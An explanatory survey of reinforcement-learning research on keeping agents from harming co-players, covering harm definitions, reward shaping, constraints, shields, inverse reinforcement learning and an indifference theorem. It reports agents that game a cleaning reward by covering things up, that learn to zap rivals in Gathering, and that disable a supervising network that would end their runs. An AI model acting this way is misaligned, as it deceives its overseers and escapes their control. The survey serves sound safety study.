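# Avoiding Harm to Others in Reinforcement Learning Without Reward Shaping, Constraints or Inverse Reinforcement Learning

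## Learning agents in a shared environment, and what counts as harming another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The world it acts in is called its environment. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to events, such as 1 for picking an apple or −100 for a crash. When other programs, animals or people share the environment, an agent can injure, rob or obstruct them in pursuit of reward, because the reward doesn't account for them. Designers usually respond by adding a penalty to the reward, setting a separate limit on behaviour, or inferring a better reward from how people act. A smaller body of research tries to prevent harm without these methods. It uses the standard terms of reinforcement learning, but its notion of harm has been much harder to settle.

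### How one agent learns

At every step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that picks the action, or gives each action a probability, in each state. Training aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ to the power k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. The value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state.

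Many algorithms estimate values for pairs of state and action instead. Q(s, a) stands for the return to expect after taking action a in state s. Q-learning improves these estimates one step at a time. Suppose action a in state s brings reward r and leads to state s′. The agent then revises its estimate by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and η is the step size. The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one that includes the reward just received.

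Murphy illustrates this with a row of three cells in which only the move out of the last cell gives a reward, of 1. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9 and η is 1. The first time the agent makes the rewarded move, the error is 1 − 0, so the estimate for that move becomes 1. On the next run, the move from the second cell into the third gives no reward, but the third cell now has an action with an estimate of 1. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the estimate rises to 0.9. One run later, the estimate for the move out of the first cell rises to 0.81. Value thus spreads backwards from the reward to the steps that lead to it. A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table of estimates with a neural network and trains it to reduce the same error.

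Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that led to a high return. Suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability of some action at 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is one half when θ is 0. Starting from there, the agent takes the action and gets a return of 2. The simplest rule adds to θ the product of the step size (0.1, say), the return (2) and the slope of the logarithm of the probability (0.5 here). θ becomes 0.1, and the probability rises to about 0.525. Most working systems first subtract the return they expected, so that an action becomes more likely only if it did better than expected. Methods that learn this expectation alongside the policy are called actor-critic methods.

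### Several agents and the social dilemma

A Markov game extends the same setting to several players. Each player has its own view of the state, its own actions and its own reward, but the next state depends on all their actions together, so each player's return depends on everyone's policy. Most commonly, each player learns separately and treats the others as part of the environment, which keeps changing as they learn. An own-reward learner is a player trained only to maximise its own reward, with no term for anyone else.

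Agents that learn only from their own reward do badly in social dilemmas, games in which each player's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off. The textbook case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, yet mutual defection is worse for both than mutual cooperation. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, extended the idea to Markov games, where cooperation is a property of a whole policy and often a matter of degree. They trained policies, played them against one another, and used the results to estimate the four payoffs. A Markov game is a social dilemma if these payoffs have the structure of one.

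Two such games recur throughout this literature, and *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes both. In Harvest, five players share an orchard and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch that has been stripped bare never regrows. Each player gains by picking fast, but the group does better if players leave some apples on the trees. In Cleanup, apples grow back more slowly as waste builds up in a body of water. Each episode begins with the water just too dirty for any apple to grow, so somebody has to leave the orchard and clean the water, which earns no reward. Later versions often have seven players, as in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025).

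To check that these games are dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues barred some players from picking in thin patches and took away others' ability to clean, then measured what each kind of player earned. The payoffs fit the definition. Ordinary learners trained only on their own reward failed to reach a good outcome for the group in either game. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses newer versions of both games and adds a third, Escape Room, in which some players must pull a lever that lowers their own reward before the rest can leave.

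### Three ways to define harm

A co-player is any other agent acting in the learner's environment, whether a program, an animal or a person. A first definition of harm is a loss to a co-player that the learner's action causes. In most of the experiments, the co-player is a simple program, and the loss is fewer points or removal from a grid. "Harm" here means a loss of reward and does not imply suffering. The experiments are small models of a robot among people, and they relate to real injury only by analogy.

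The easiest definition of harm to apply is a list of harmful events. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) count the collisions in which a robot incapacitates a cat. The cat is a marker that moves at random, so there is little else to measure.

Philosophers more often define harm by comparison: an act harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. They take the utility the person would have had if the agent had taken a default action, subtract the utility the person actually got, and count the difference only when it is positive. When it is uncertain what would have happened, they average over the possibilities consistent with what did happen. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients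 and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But the second treatment kills 20% of the half who would have recovered untreated, or one patient in ten, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is 0.

Harm can also be defined in reinforcement learning terms as a fall in the co-player's expected future return compared with some baseline behaviour by the learner. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measures harm to bystanders in this form, but uses the bystander's influence over future states instead of its reward. Because the definition includes future effects, it captures slow damage. But because it averages over outcomes, it can miss harm that is offset by benefits. Both treatments raise expected survival from 50% to 80%, so neither counts as harmful, even though the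 second drug kills some patients. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that the change in expected utility equals expected benefit minus expected harm, so an agent that maximises expected utility will accept more harm for an equal increase in benefit.

The table applies the three definitions to four cases. The baseline is the learner standing still, γ is 0.99, and the middle column covers only the immediate outcome.

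| What the learner does | Harmful event | Immediate loss compared with standing still | Fall in the co-player's future return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs into a co-player, which leaves the game for good | Yes | Yes | 100, if the co-player was earning 1 per step |
| Takes the last apple in a patch | Only if the designer listed it | 1 at most, if the co-player was about to eat it | About 9.5, if the patch would have fed the co-player one apple every ten steps |
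| Leaves the dirty water as it is | No | None | None |
| Robs a co-player that another agent would have robbed a moment later | Yes | None | None |

Only the collision counts as harm under all three definitions. The results in the other rows depend on the baseline, and a different but equally reasonable baseline reverses several of them.

In the apple example, if the learner had left the last apple and a third player had eaten it one step later, the patch would have died anyway, so the learner's contribution to the loss is almost nothing. In a crowded orchard the same reasoning applies to every picker, so each is judged nearly harmless even though together they destroy the patch. If the learner's act is instead compared with a rule under which everybody spares the last apple, the loss attributed to it is again 9.5.

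Whether failing to help counts as harm depends entirely on the baseline. In an example that Richens and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. This does not harm Bob if the default is that she keeps them, but it does if she is a shop clerk and he has already paid, because the default is then that she hands them over. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) makes the same point with a waiter who gets no tip. The waiter is harmed in the United States, where waiters can count on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects them. Similarly, the player who stays out of the dirty water has harmed no one if the baseline is standing still, but if the baseline is taking its turn at cleaning, it has deprived the others of every apple that would have grown.

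Philosophers call the robbery a case of preemption. Simply comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise implies that Alice did not harm Bob, since Eve would have robbed him a moment later. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion. Richens and colleagues remove the effect of Alice's act on Eve from the comparison. They ask how Bob would have fared if Alice had held back and Eve had still done nothing, as she actually did. Bob would have kept his clubs, so Alice harmed him. Beckers and colleagues get the same result from a formal theory of causation that allows some facts to stay fixed while the act changes. They object that Richens and colleagues give no principle for choosing which effects to remove, so the modeller can choose them to get a desired answer. They also object to measuring harm against a default action, because a doctor who follows the guidelines and sets off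 a rare, severe allergic reaction has taken the default action and so would count as having harmed nobody. Under their own definition, an act does harm when it causes a person to end up below a default level of well-being.

That still leaves a choice of which alternatives to consider, as Beckers and colleagues admit. They describe a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him far worse. If the car could only swerve or carry on, it harmed Bob but spared him something worse, and the maker has a defence. If it could also have alerted Bob, who believes he could have steered clear, the defence fails. The crash is the same in both descriptions, and only the list of alternatives differs. They regard this flexibility as a strength because it shows what the parties disagree about.

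In a simulator, researchers can return to the same state, replay it with a different action and measure the co-player's loss directly, which is seldom possible in the real world. But they still have to choose which action to replay as the baseline. A report that a method halves harm means little unless readers know which baseline the researchers used and which events they counted as harm.

### Collateral harm and profitable harm

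Under any definition of harm, it matters a great deal whether the harm benefits the learner. Collateral harm does not raise the learner's return and happens only because nothing counts against it. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose reward covers the state of the room but omits the cat. Profitable harm raises the learner's own return.

Leibo and colleagues show how agents can learn to harm each other without being directly rewarded for it. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples, and each can temporarily remove the other from play by hitting it twice with a beam. Hits earn no reward, and their only benefit is that removing the rival leaves the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million training steps, players fired most where apples were scarce and removed rivals stayed out for a long time, and much less where apples were plentiful. Where further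 training changed the firing rate, it nearly always increased it.

A method that prevents collateral harm may do nothing to prevent harm that benefits the learner. Suppose the method makes the learner count a co-player's losses at a fraction w of its own. If the harm brings the learner nothing, any w above zero is enough to prevent it. If the harm saves the learner a little time, a small w is still enough. For example, suppose the route through a co-player reaches a reward of 1 in 15 steps and the route around it takes 17. With the figures given earlier, the detour lowers the learner's return by less than 0.02, so if the collision lowers the co-player's return by 1, a w of 0.02 prevents it. In Gathering, when apples are scarce, the shooter may get every apple that its absent rival misses. Its gain then equals the rival's loss, and firing stays worthwhile until w reaches 1, when the learner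 gives its rival's apples the same weight as its own.

Experiments do not always separate the two kinds. The cat in the test by Bussmann and colleagues looks like a bystander, but it is also the only thing that can disable the robot, so a robot that removes the cat survives more easily.

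## What the three excluded methods are, and what is left without them

The three usual remedies for harm are reward shaping, constraints and inverse reinforcement learning. Each term has an exact definition, and that of shaping differs so much from everyday use that it changes what "without reward shaping" can mean.

### Reward shaping and reward modification

Reward shaping trains an agent on R + F, where R is the reward for the task and F is an extra reward that the designer adds to speed up learning. Researchers still judge the agent by R alone. A badly chosen F can ruin the result. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle that moves along a line of states, losing 1 at every step and gaining 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. The bicycle can then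 earn 1 per round trip by riding back and forth for ever, which adds up to more than it would get by reaching the goal. In an experiment from 1998, the agent was rewarded for driving towards the goal but not punished for driving away, and it drove in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the kind of extra reward that cannot cause this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each move from s to s′ the reward

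F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that this addition, known as potential-based shaping, leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that any other extra reward that depends on the move made changes the optimal policy in at least one environment.

An example shows why. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the learner earns 1 on reaching a goal. The short route takes two steps and is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, but the learner runs into a co-player on the way. The detour takes three steps, hurts nobody and is worth 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, so the learner takes the short route. The designer now gives the collision square a potential of −10 and every other state a potential of 0. Stepping onto the square adds 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9 to the reward. Stepping off it to the goal adds 0.9 × 0 − (−10) = +10, which is worth 9 because it comes one step later. The two amounts cancel, so the short route is still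 worth 0.9 and the learner still runs into the co-player. A learner that stayed on the square forever would also recover the 9, by receiving 1 per step.

The same cancellation happens on every route, so the agent's return always changes by −Φ of its starting state and the order of the policies stays the same. Ending the run at the collision does not prevent this. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the standard condition for tasks that end is a potential of 0 in the final state, and that breaking it changes the solution the agent learns.

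Shaping in the strict sense therefore cannot make an optimal agent less harmful, unless a harmless policy was already optimal. It does change how an agent behaves while learning, and with several agents it can affect which outcome they reach. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends the theorem to Nash equilibria, the sets of policies in which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. Shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged, but it may lead the learners to a different one (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*).

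To prevent profitable harm, a designer has to modify the reward, which changes what the agent is trying to maximise. A penalty of 9 for the collision, with no refund, lowers the value of the short route to −8.1 and makes the detour better. Many authors call this shaping too. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that the literature sometimes uses the term for arbitrary changes to the reward, and *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) applies it to rewards that agents receive for the group's success. Garrido-Merchán objects to treating such changes as shaping. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma receive the sum of their rewards, then with the payoffs given earlier, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each, one-sided defection 4 and mutual defection 2, so cooperating is best whatever the other player does. Garrido-Merchán argues that this may be good engineering,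 but it is a different game, and researchers should report it as a change to the problem.

The two senses of reward shaping are easily confused. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (Mehta and Shah, 2026), for example, describes its method of giving agents artificial guilt as reward shaping. Two agents take turns choosing, for both of them, between a sure payoff and a lottery with even odds. The chooser's reward is its own payoff, but if it picked the lottery, the reward is reduced by w times any amount by which the partner's winnings fall below the lottery's average. This penalty is not a difference of potentials, and later rewards do not cancel it, so it changes the agents' behaviour. They took the sure payoff in 10% of their choices at w = 0, 15% at w = 0.5, 40% at w = 1 and 46% at w = 1.118. People playing a similar game took it in 48%.

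Mehta and Shah took the weight of 1.118 from the mood ratings of 40 people. It measures how much further a person's happiness fell after a partner's loss when that person, rather than the partner, had made the choice. The standard error is 7.39, more than six times the estimate, so the weight is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Mehta and Shah also trained each version only once. The experiment clearly shows that a penalty of this kind changes what agents do, but it gives little reason to think that 1.118 is the right weight.

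### Constraints, shields and vetoes

A constraint keeps the task reward and sets a separate limit on behaviour. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function c and a limit d. The cost function puts a number on harmful states in the way that the reward puts a number on useful ones. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) states the problem as finding the policy π that will

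maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected discounted sum of rewards and J_c the expected discounted sum of costs. A designer can use several cost functions, each with its own limit. The limit applies to an average. If a collision costs 1 and d is 0.1, the agent may still collide in about one run in ten, or more often if the collisions come late and discounting shrinks their cost.

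*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) tries to keep each update of the policy within the limits. Lagrangian methods instead train the agent to maximise J_r − λ(J_c − d). The algorithm raises the weight λ while the agent exceeds the limit d and lowers it when the agent is well within the limit. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accurately describes these methods as penalising violations in the reward objective, since at any moment of training the agent is maximising a reward that includes a penalty. The advantage for the designer is that the algorithm finds the weight. But λ rises only after the agent has done too much harm, so some co-players are harmed during training.

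A shield prevents the agent from taking harmful actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the water in the tank never falls below one litre". It combines the rule with a rough model of the environment and treats the two as a game, in which the environment tries to force a violation and the system tries to avoid one. Solving the game identifies the states from which the system can no longer guarantee that it will avoid a violation. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so the shield must forbid full speed while the car still seems safe. The shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after the agent and replace its choice only if that choice is unsafe. Either way, it works both during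 and after training and leaves the reward unchanged.

The drawback of shielding is that it needs a model that allows for everything the real environment might do, though the model can be coarse. If the environment includes people, a cautious model has to let them step almost anywhere, and a robot that must be safe against every possible step can hardly move. Models with probabilities are less strict, but according to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, existing shields need the exact probabilities. The paper proposes learning ranges for the probabilities that matter to the rule.

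A veto can also rely on a trained network. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) builds a small world where people ask an agent for water while it has its own task to do. A network grades every action between 0 and 1 according to the worst harm that action makes unavoidable. The agent may choose only among actions graded at least 0.5, or the best-graded ones if none reaches that, and it follows its own reward within this set. Suppose the water is poisoned and the person can wait two more steps. Handing over the water scores 0. Carrying on with the task scores 0.2, because too little time then remains to replace the water and deliver it. Replacing the water scores 1, so the agent must do that. A large enough reward can outweigh a fixed penalty, but no reward can override this veto. Balogh fixed the scale of harms before training.

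A shield or veto limits the agent's actions without making it value the co-player. The agent still maximises its own return with the actions left to it, so if somebody removes the filter, nothing else stops it from causing harm that increases its return.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of someone's behaviour and looks for a reward under which that behaviour would be optimal or close to it. An agent can then maximise the inferred reward. If the people in the record walk round a cat, the inferred reward should favour doing so, without anyone having to write a rule about cats.

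The main difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. By the theorem on shaping, adding any potential to a reward leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, so even endless observation of perfect behaviour cannot show which potential the person's reward contains. This ambiguity is harmless because the best actions are the same for every potential. But a reward of zero everywhere also fits, since it makes every policy optimal, and an agent that maximises it has no reason to behave like the person, even in the same environment. Other rewards may have the same optimal actions as the person's reward in the environment where the record was made, but different ones in a new environment. Observing people in several tasks narrows the choice, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) offers a general framework for working out how far different kinds of data can narrow it.

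Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, introduced in 2016, makes inferring the reward part of a game. A person and a machine act together and both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine therefore has an incentive to watch, ask and leave room for correction, and the person has an incentive to show what matters as well as do the task well. Bystanders count only as far as the person's reward includes them, so a machine that serves that person perfectly can still harm someone else.

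### What each method asks of the designer

Hand-written penalties and constraints need a list of harms, and penalties work well when the designer can write one. In *RLVP* (2026), agents learned system administration and customer service from a reward for the outcome alone. They solved the tasks, but in nearly every episode they broke rules that the outcome did not depend on, such as checking a precondition before acting or not repeating a request that had just been refused. Adding a penalty for these violations cut them to almost none while success stayed high. Anyone who wants to do without penalties has to account for this result, because it applies to every harm that a person can name and a program can check.

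Problems arise when nobody has listed a harm, or when an agent can earn reward in unintended ways. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a cleaning agent with a hand-written reward. After 500 episodes, the agent scored 23 on that reward and 0 on the real objective, and in its final run it made two moves that covered things up and no deliveries. A second agent, trained with an additional weighted term that the paper calls a constraint, also scored 23 but covered nothing up and reached 2 on the real objective. The fix worked, but it required a designer who had thought of concealment, and the second agent also trained for 300 more episodes.

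Choosing the weight is another difficulty. In the experiment with artificial guilt, raising w from 0.5 to 1 increased the share of safe choices from 15% to 40%, and nothing in the game determines which weight is right. A constraint replaces the weight with a limit, such as at most one collision in a thousand runs. The limit is easier to explain, but someone still has to choose it. Shields need no weight, but they require a rule in formal language and a model of everyone nearby.

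Inverse reinforcement learning needs no list or weight, but it needs records of people in the situations that matter. Collisions and other serious harms are rare, so ordinary records contain few moments when somebody gave something up to avoid one. Rathva and Mishra (2026), in *Embedded Safety-Aligned Intelligence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give much the same reasons for looking beyond all three methods. They write that designers have to write the signals by hand, collect human preferences, or impose limits that stay outside the learning process.

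### Two readings of "without"

Potential-based reward shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so we would lose nothing by giving up only that kind. People who want to avoid harm without reward shaping must therefore mean one of two other things by the term.

On the loose reading, nobody writes a penalty for harm by hand, but the agent may maximise an intrinsic reward as well as its task reward, provided that it computes the intrinsic reward from its own experience or its own network. On the strict reading, the agent maximises only its task reward, and nothing filters its actions before they take effect. Any concern for co-players has to come from some other part of the system.

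The choice of reading determines whether many proposals count. Rathva and Mishra present their method as an alternative to external reward shaping because a learned internal state predicts harm. But they subtract a penalty based on that prediction from the reward, so the method fails the strict reading. It also has trouble with the loose reading, because the network only learns to predict a harm signal that someone defines from outside. A harm signal is any input to training whose value depends on what actually happens to the co-player.

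Under one reading or the other, concern for co-players could still enter at five places.

- An intrinsic reward. The agent might compute how a co-player is faring and add the result to its own reward. This modifies the reward, so it fits only the loose reading.
- The update rule. A designer could change how the agent learns from its reward while leaving the reward alone. Many such changes are reward modifications in disguise. In the Q-learning rule, subtracting a number inside the square brackets has exactly the same effect as subtracting it from r. Making the step size η smaller after harmful actions is a real exception, but in an environment without chance it only slows learning, and the estimates settle at the same values as long as the agent keeps trying every action.
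- The architecture or representation. The network might use the same internal features for its own situation and for a co-player's, so that whatever it learns about one carries over to the other.
- The starting parameters. An agent might begin training with a disposition against harm. For Q-learning with a table of estimates, Bahrpeyma reports an exact equivalence: adding a potential to the reward has the same effect on learning as starting the estimates at that potential. Further learning on the task reward therefore wears such a start away wherever harm pays.
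- The behaviour of co-players. If they retaliate, leave or stop cooperating, harming them lowers the learner's own return. Nothing inside the learner has to change, but the co-players need the power to respond.

### A three-part test

Methods can be classified by what the agent maximises, where a harm signal enters, and who decided what counts as harm. A method meets the strict reading only if the agent maximises its own task return alone, with every action open to it. It meets the loose reading if something other than a designer's list determines what counts as harm. Asking where the harm signal enters guards against methods that seem to produce concern for others without one, since training cannot respond to harm that does not affect anything the agent learns from.

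| Method | What the agent maximises | Where a harm signal enters | Who decided what counts as harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-reward learner | Its own return | Nowhere, unless co-players' reactions affect its reward | Nobody |
| Hand-written penalty | Its own return minus penalties | The reward | The designer, event by event |
| Artificial guilt (Mehta and Shah) | Its own payoff minus 1.118 times the partner's shortfall | The reward | Mehta and Shah |
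| Lagrangian constraint | Its own return minus a weighted cost | The cost function | The designer |
| Shield | Its own return, among permitted actions | The rule that decides which actions are safe | The author of the rule |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The inferred reward | The record of behaviour, if those people avoided harm | The people observed, as the algorithm interprets them |
| Learned harm prediction (Rathva and Mishra) | Its own return minus a penalty from predicted harm | The training of the predictor | Whoever defines the harm signal |

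On the third question, artificial guilt takes only its weight from human volunteers, whose ratings settled how much a shortfall counts. Mehta and Shah decided that a shortfall means lottery winnings below the lottery's average, and that a sure payoff never causes one. An agent that picks a sure payoff of almost nothing over a generous lottery therefore incurs no guilt in this sense, even though its choice leaves its partner much worse off on average.

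## Why an agent that learns only from its own reward is indifferent to harm

An agent that learns only from its own reward gets no signal about harm to its co-players unless their reactions change that reward. Balogh proves that such an agent is indifferent to harm, in the sense that it would learn exactly the same behaviour if different events hurt the co-player and everything else stayed the same. This is the clearest formal argument that concern for others has to come from outside the agent's own reward. Its premises determine whether it rules out every method that uses no reward modification, constraints or inverse reinforcement learning.

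### The water-giving world

Balogh's agent has its own task in a small simulated world where people sometimes ask it for water. While nobody is waiting, a request arrives at the next step with probability 0.5, and the agent has two steps to serve it. The water may be poisoned. At each step the agent can hand water to someone, replace the water, or do its task. It can also do a faster version of the task, which earns one more point but uses up the time left for the request. Missing a deadline counts as a lapse, and handing anyone poisoned water counts as a poisoning.

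In a version with four people, Balogh tested an agent with no measure of harm. Its inputs showed who was thirsty, but its objective didn't depend on that. It caused 0.354 lapses per step and almost no poisonings, because it hardly ever gave anyone water. That is the lapse rate for an agent that always does the fast task and misses every request, since requests come only about once in three steps. The rate is slightly above a third because it gives early steps more weight, and most runs begin with somebody waiting. No agent can get below 0.0118, because some runs begin with one step left and only poisoned water to give.

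### The proof

The objective in Balogh's theorem is the agent's own expected return. The effects of actions, the starting states, the discount factor, the agent's inputs and its starting parameters do not depend on what counts as harm to the co-player. The agent can use any learning rule that depends only on that objective and those starting parameters. Two worlds can therefore share all of this and differ only in which outcomes harm the co-player.

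Any given policy earns the same return in both worlds, because the return does not depend on harm. The gradient of the return with respect to the policy's parameters is therefore also the same. Both agents start from the same parameters and make the same first update, so they also make the same second update, and so on until training ends with identical policies.

As a check, Balogh inverted every harm label in the water-giving world and retrained the agent. The policy was bit-for-bit identical to the original throughout training. This was expected, because a program that never reads the labels cannot respond to them, but it confirms that no label had leaked into the training.

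### How indifference turns into harm

An indifferent agent is not hostile, and it can do good by accident. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes a deep Q-network that had to reach a goal in an environment with vats, some of which had a person trapped inside. Smashing an occupied vat frees the person, but smashing an empty one does needless damage. With only the task reward, the agent smashed any vat on its shortest route, so it freed people and destroyed property only because the vats were in its way. When a penalty for damage was added, it left most vats intact but rarely rescued anyone. Only an agent that also had a reward for empathy smashed the occupied vats and went around the empty ones.

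When resources are limited, however, an indifferent agent tends to cause harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose objective mentions only some of them. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned feature ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could still give up a little of an unmentioned feature to gain more of a mentioned one.

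In one of their examples, a system that ranks posts affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designer wants the sum of the four to be high, but none can fall below 0 and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If each starts at 5, the total is 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to 0, so the total falls to 14.1.

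The objective of an agent that learns only from its own reward does not include a co-player's welfare, which is therefore an unmentioned feature. The model of unmentioned features assumes that the robot pursues its objective to the limit and that all the features compete for the same resources. It fits the apple-collecting game Gathering well, because the learner cannot have any apple that a rival eats. It does not cover harm that frees nothing the learner can use, as when a robot could just as easily pass on either side of a cat.

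### What has to come from outside

The first of Balogh's two corollaries extends the theorem from reward to every other source an agent might learn from, such as policies it imitates or praise it receives. If no source depends on what happens to the co-player, the agent stays indifferent under any learning rule. For the agent to stop being indifferent, at least one source must therefore depend on the co-player's outcome. Balogh calls such a source a witness, and it is a harm signal in the sense used earlier.

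A witness shows what happened to the co-player, but not whether it was bad. The second corollary is that this judgement must be either inherited, meaning somebody builds it in, or instrumental, meaning the agent learns it because some outcomes bring reward. The signal in the water-giving world is instrumental. A person who gets clean water in time thanks the agent, and the thanks can count as 3 points of reward. An agent that receives this reward has a reason to serve people, but with one step left it has that reason only if its own task is worth less than 3 points.

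Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an agent cannot work out what people want from their behaviour alone, so watching people is not enough to teach it what counts as harm. The agent must also assume something about how people turn wants into actions. Someone who brings water to the thirsty may want others to be well and choose sensibly, but the same behaviour fits someone who wants others to suffer and always picks the action that serves this aim worst. Watching the person in more situations does not help, because both explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help either, because reversing both the aim and the way of choosing adds almost nothing to the description.

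Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions that do not come from observation, and they compare this with Hume's argument that an "ought" cannot follow from an "is". People share many such assumptions, so inference can still work in practice, but somebody has to supply them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) makes a related objection to extracting obligations from records of behaviour. If people who take goods from a shop always pay, and people going to the tenth floor always take the lift, the record does not show that paying is a norm and taking the lift is not.

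### Penalties that the agent can afford

The simplest response to the theorem is to add a hand-written penalty. In the water-giving world, suppose that being thanked gives a reward of R, the agent's own task gives r, and a lapse carries a penalty of c. With one step left to serve a request, serving it earns R and doing the task earns r − c. The lapse therefore earns more whenever r exceeds R + c, so a large enough task reward outweighs any fixed penalty. Balogh checked this with R = 3. For penalties of 1, 3, 10, 100 and 1000, harm earns more once the agent's own task is worth more than 4, 6, 13, 103 and 1003.

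Balogh also examines a multiplicative gate, which multiplies the value of a harmful action by a factor g between 0 and 1. This gate is harder to overcome with reward, because the value of an action includes all the reward the agent expects afterwards. If the task gives a high reward at every step, that future is worth about 15 times the reward for one step, and the gate shrinks all of it. Raising the regular reward therefore makes the agent choose harm only if g is above about 0.936. A large one-off reward for the harmful action can still overcome a lower g. If the usual reward is 1, the one-off reward must exceed 36 when g is 0.5, 3,391 when g is 0.01, and about 34 million when g is one millionth.

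These failures arise because the penalty for harm does not grow as fast as the gain. When it does, as when a learner in Gathering gives its rival's apples the same weight as its own, no reward is large enough to outweigh it. But many harms do not grow with the gain from them. A collision injures a person just as badly whether it saves the robot one second or earns it a large reward.

Balogh found another way to make the agent's loss from harm grow with its own reward. A supervising network ends the run as soon as the agent proposes a harmful action. The agent then loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards, so harm never increases its total reward, however high the reward for its own task. The drawback is that an agent able to disable the supervisor gets the most reward by doing so once the reward for its own task exceeds about 3.7, with the reward for thanks still at 3. In simulations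 with a task reward of 6, the agents frequently disabled the supervisor in all five training runs.

### When a penalty is large enough

Balogh accepts that real rewards have limits and that a designer who knows them can set a large enough penalty. If the agent's action values always lie between −M and M, any penalty above 2M is enough. These values include all discounted future rewards, so M is usually much larger than any single reward. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values can reach 100, so the penalty must exceed 200 to be certain to work.

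Knowledge of the environment can make the calculation more precise. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, assume that once an accident has become unavoidable, it happens within H steps, as when a car is already going too fast to stop for a pedestrian. After the accident the agent receives −C at every step for ever. They prove that, in an environment without chance, an optimal agent always avoids accidents it can still avoid if

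C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 if H is 10, 1.7 if H is 100, and 151 if H is 500. Slow damage, such as the gradual ruin of an orchard, therefore needs a far larger penalty than a collision. The formula also relies on the accident ending the agent's task. An agent that can harm a co-player and carry on earning is a different case.

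*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) covers environments where chance affects outcomes. It derives how low the reward for an unsafe final state must be for every optimal policy to make that state as unlikely as possible. This threshold is (R_min − R_max) × D / C, or the lowest ordinary reward if that is lower. D is the longest expected duration of a run, and C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. If rewards run from −0.1 to 1, D is 20 and C is 0.5, the reward for the unsafe state must be below −44. As C approaches 0, the required penalty grows without limit. Penalties much larger than necessary slow learning. The paper's algorithm estimates the penalty from the rewards and values the agent encounters during training, so a designer doesn't have to choose its size but still has to mark the unsafe states.

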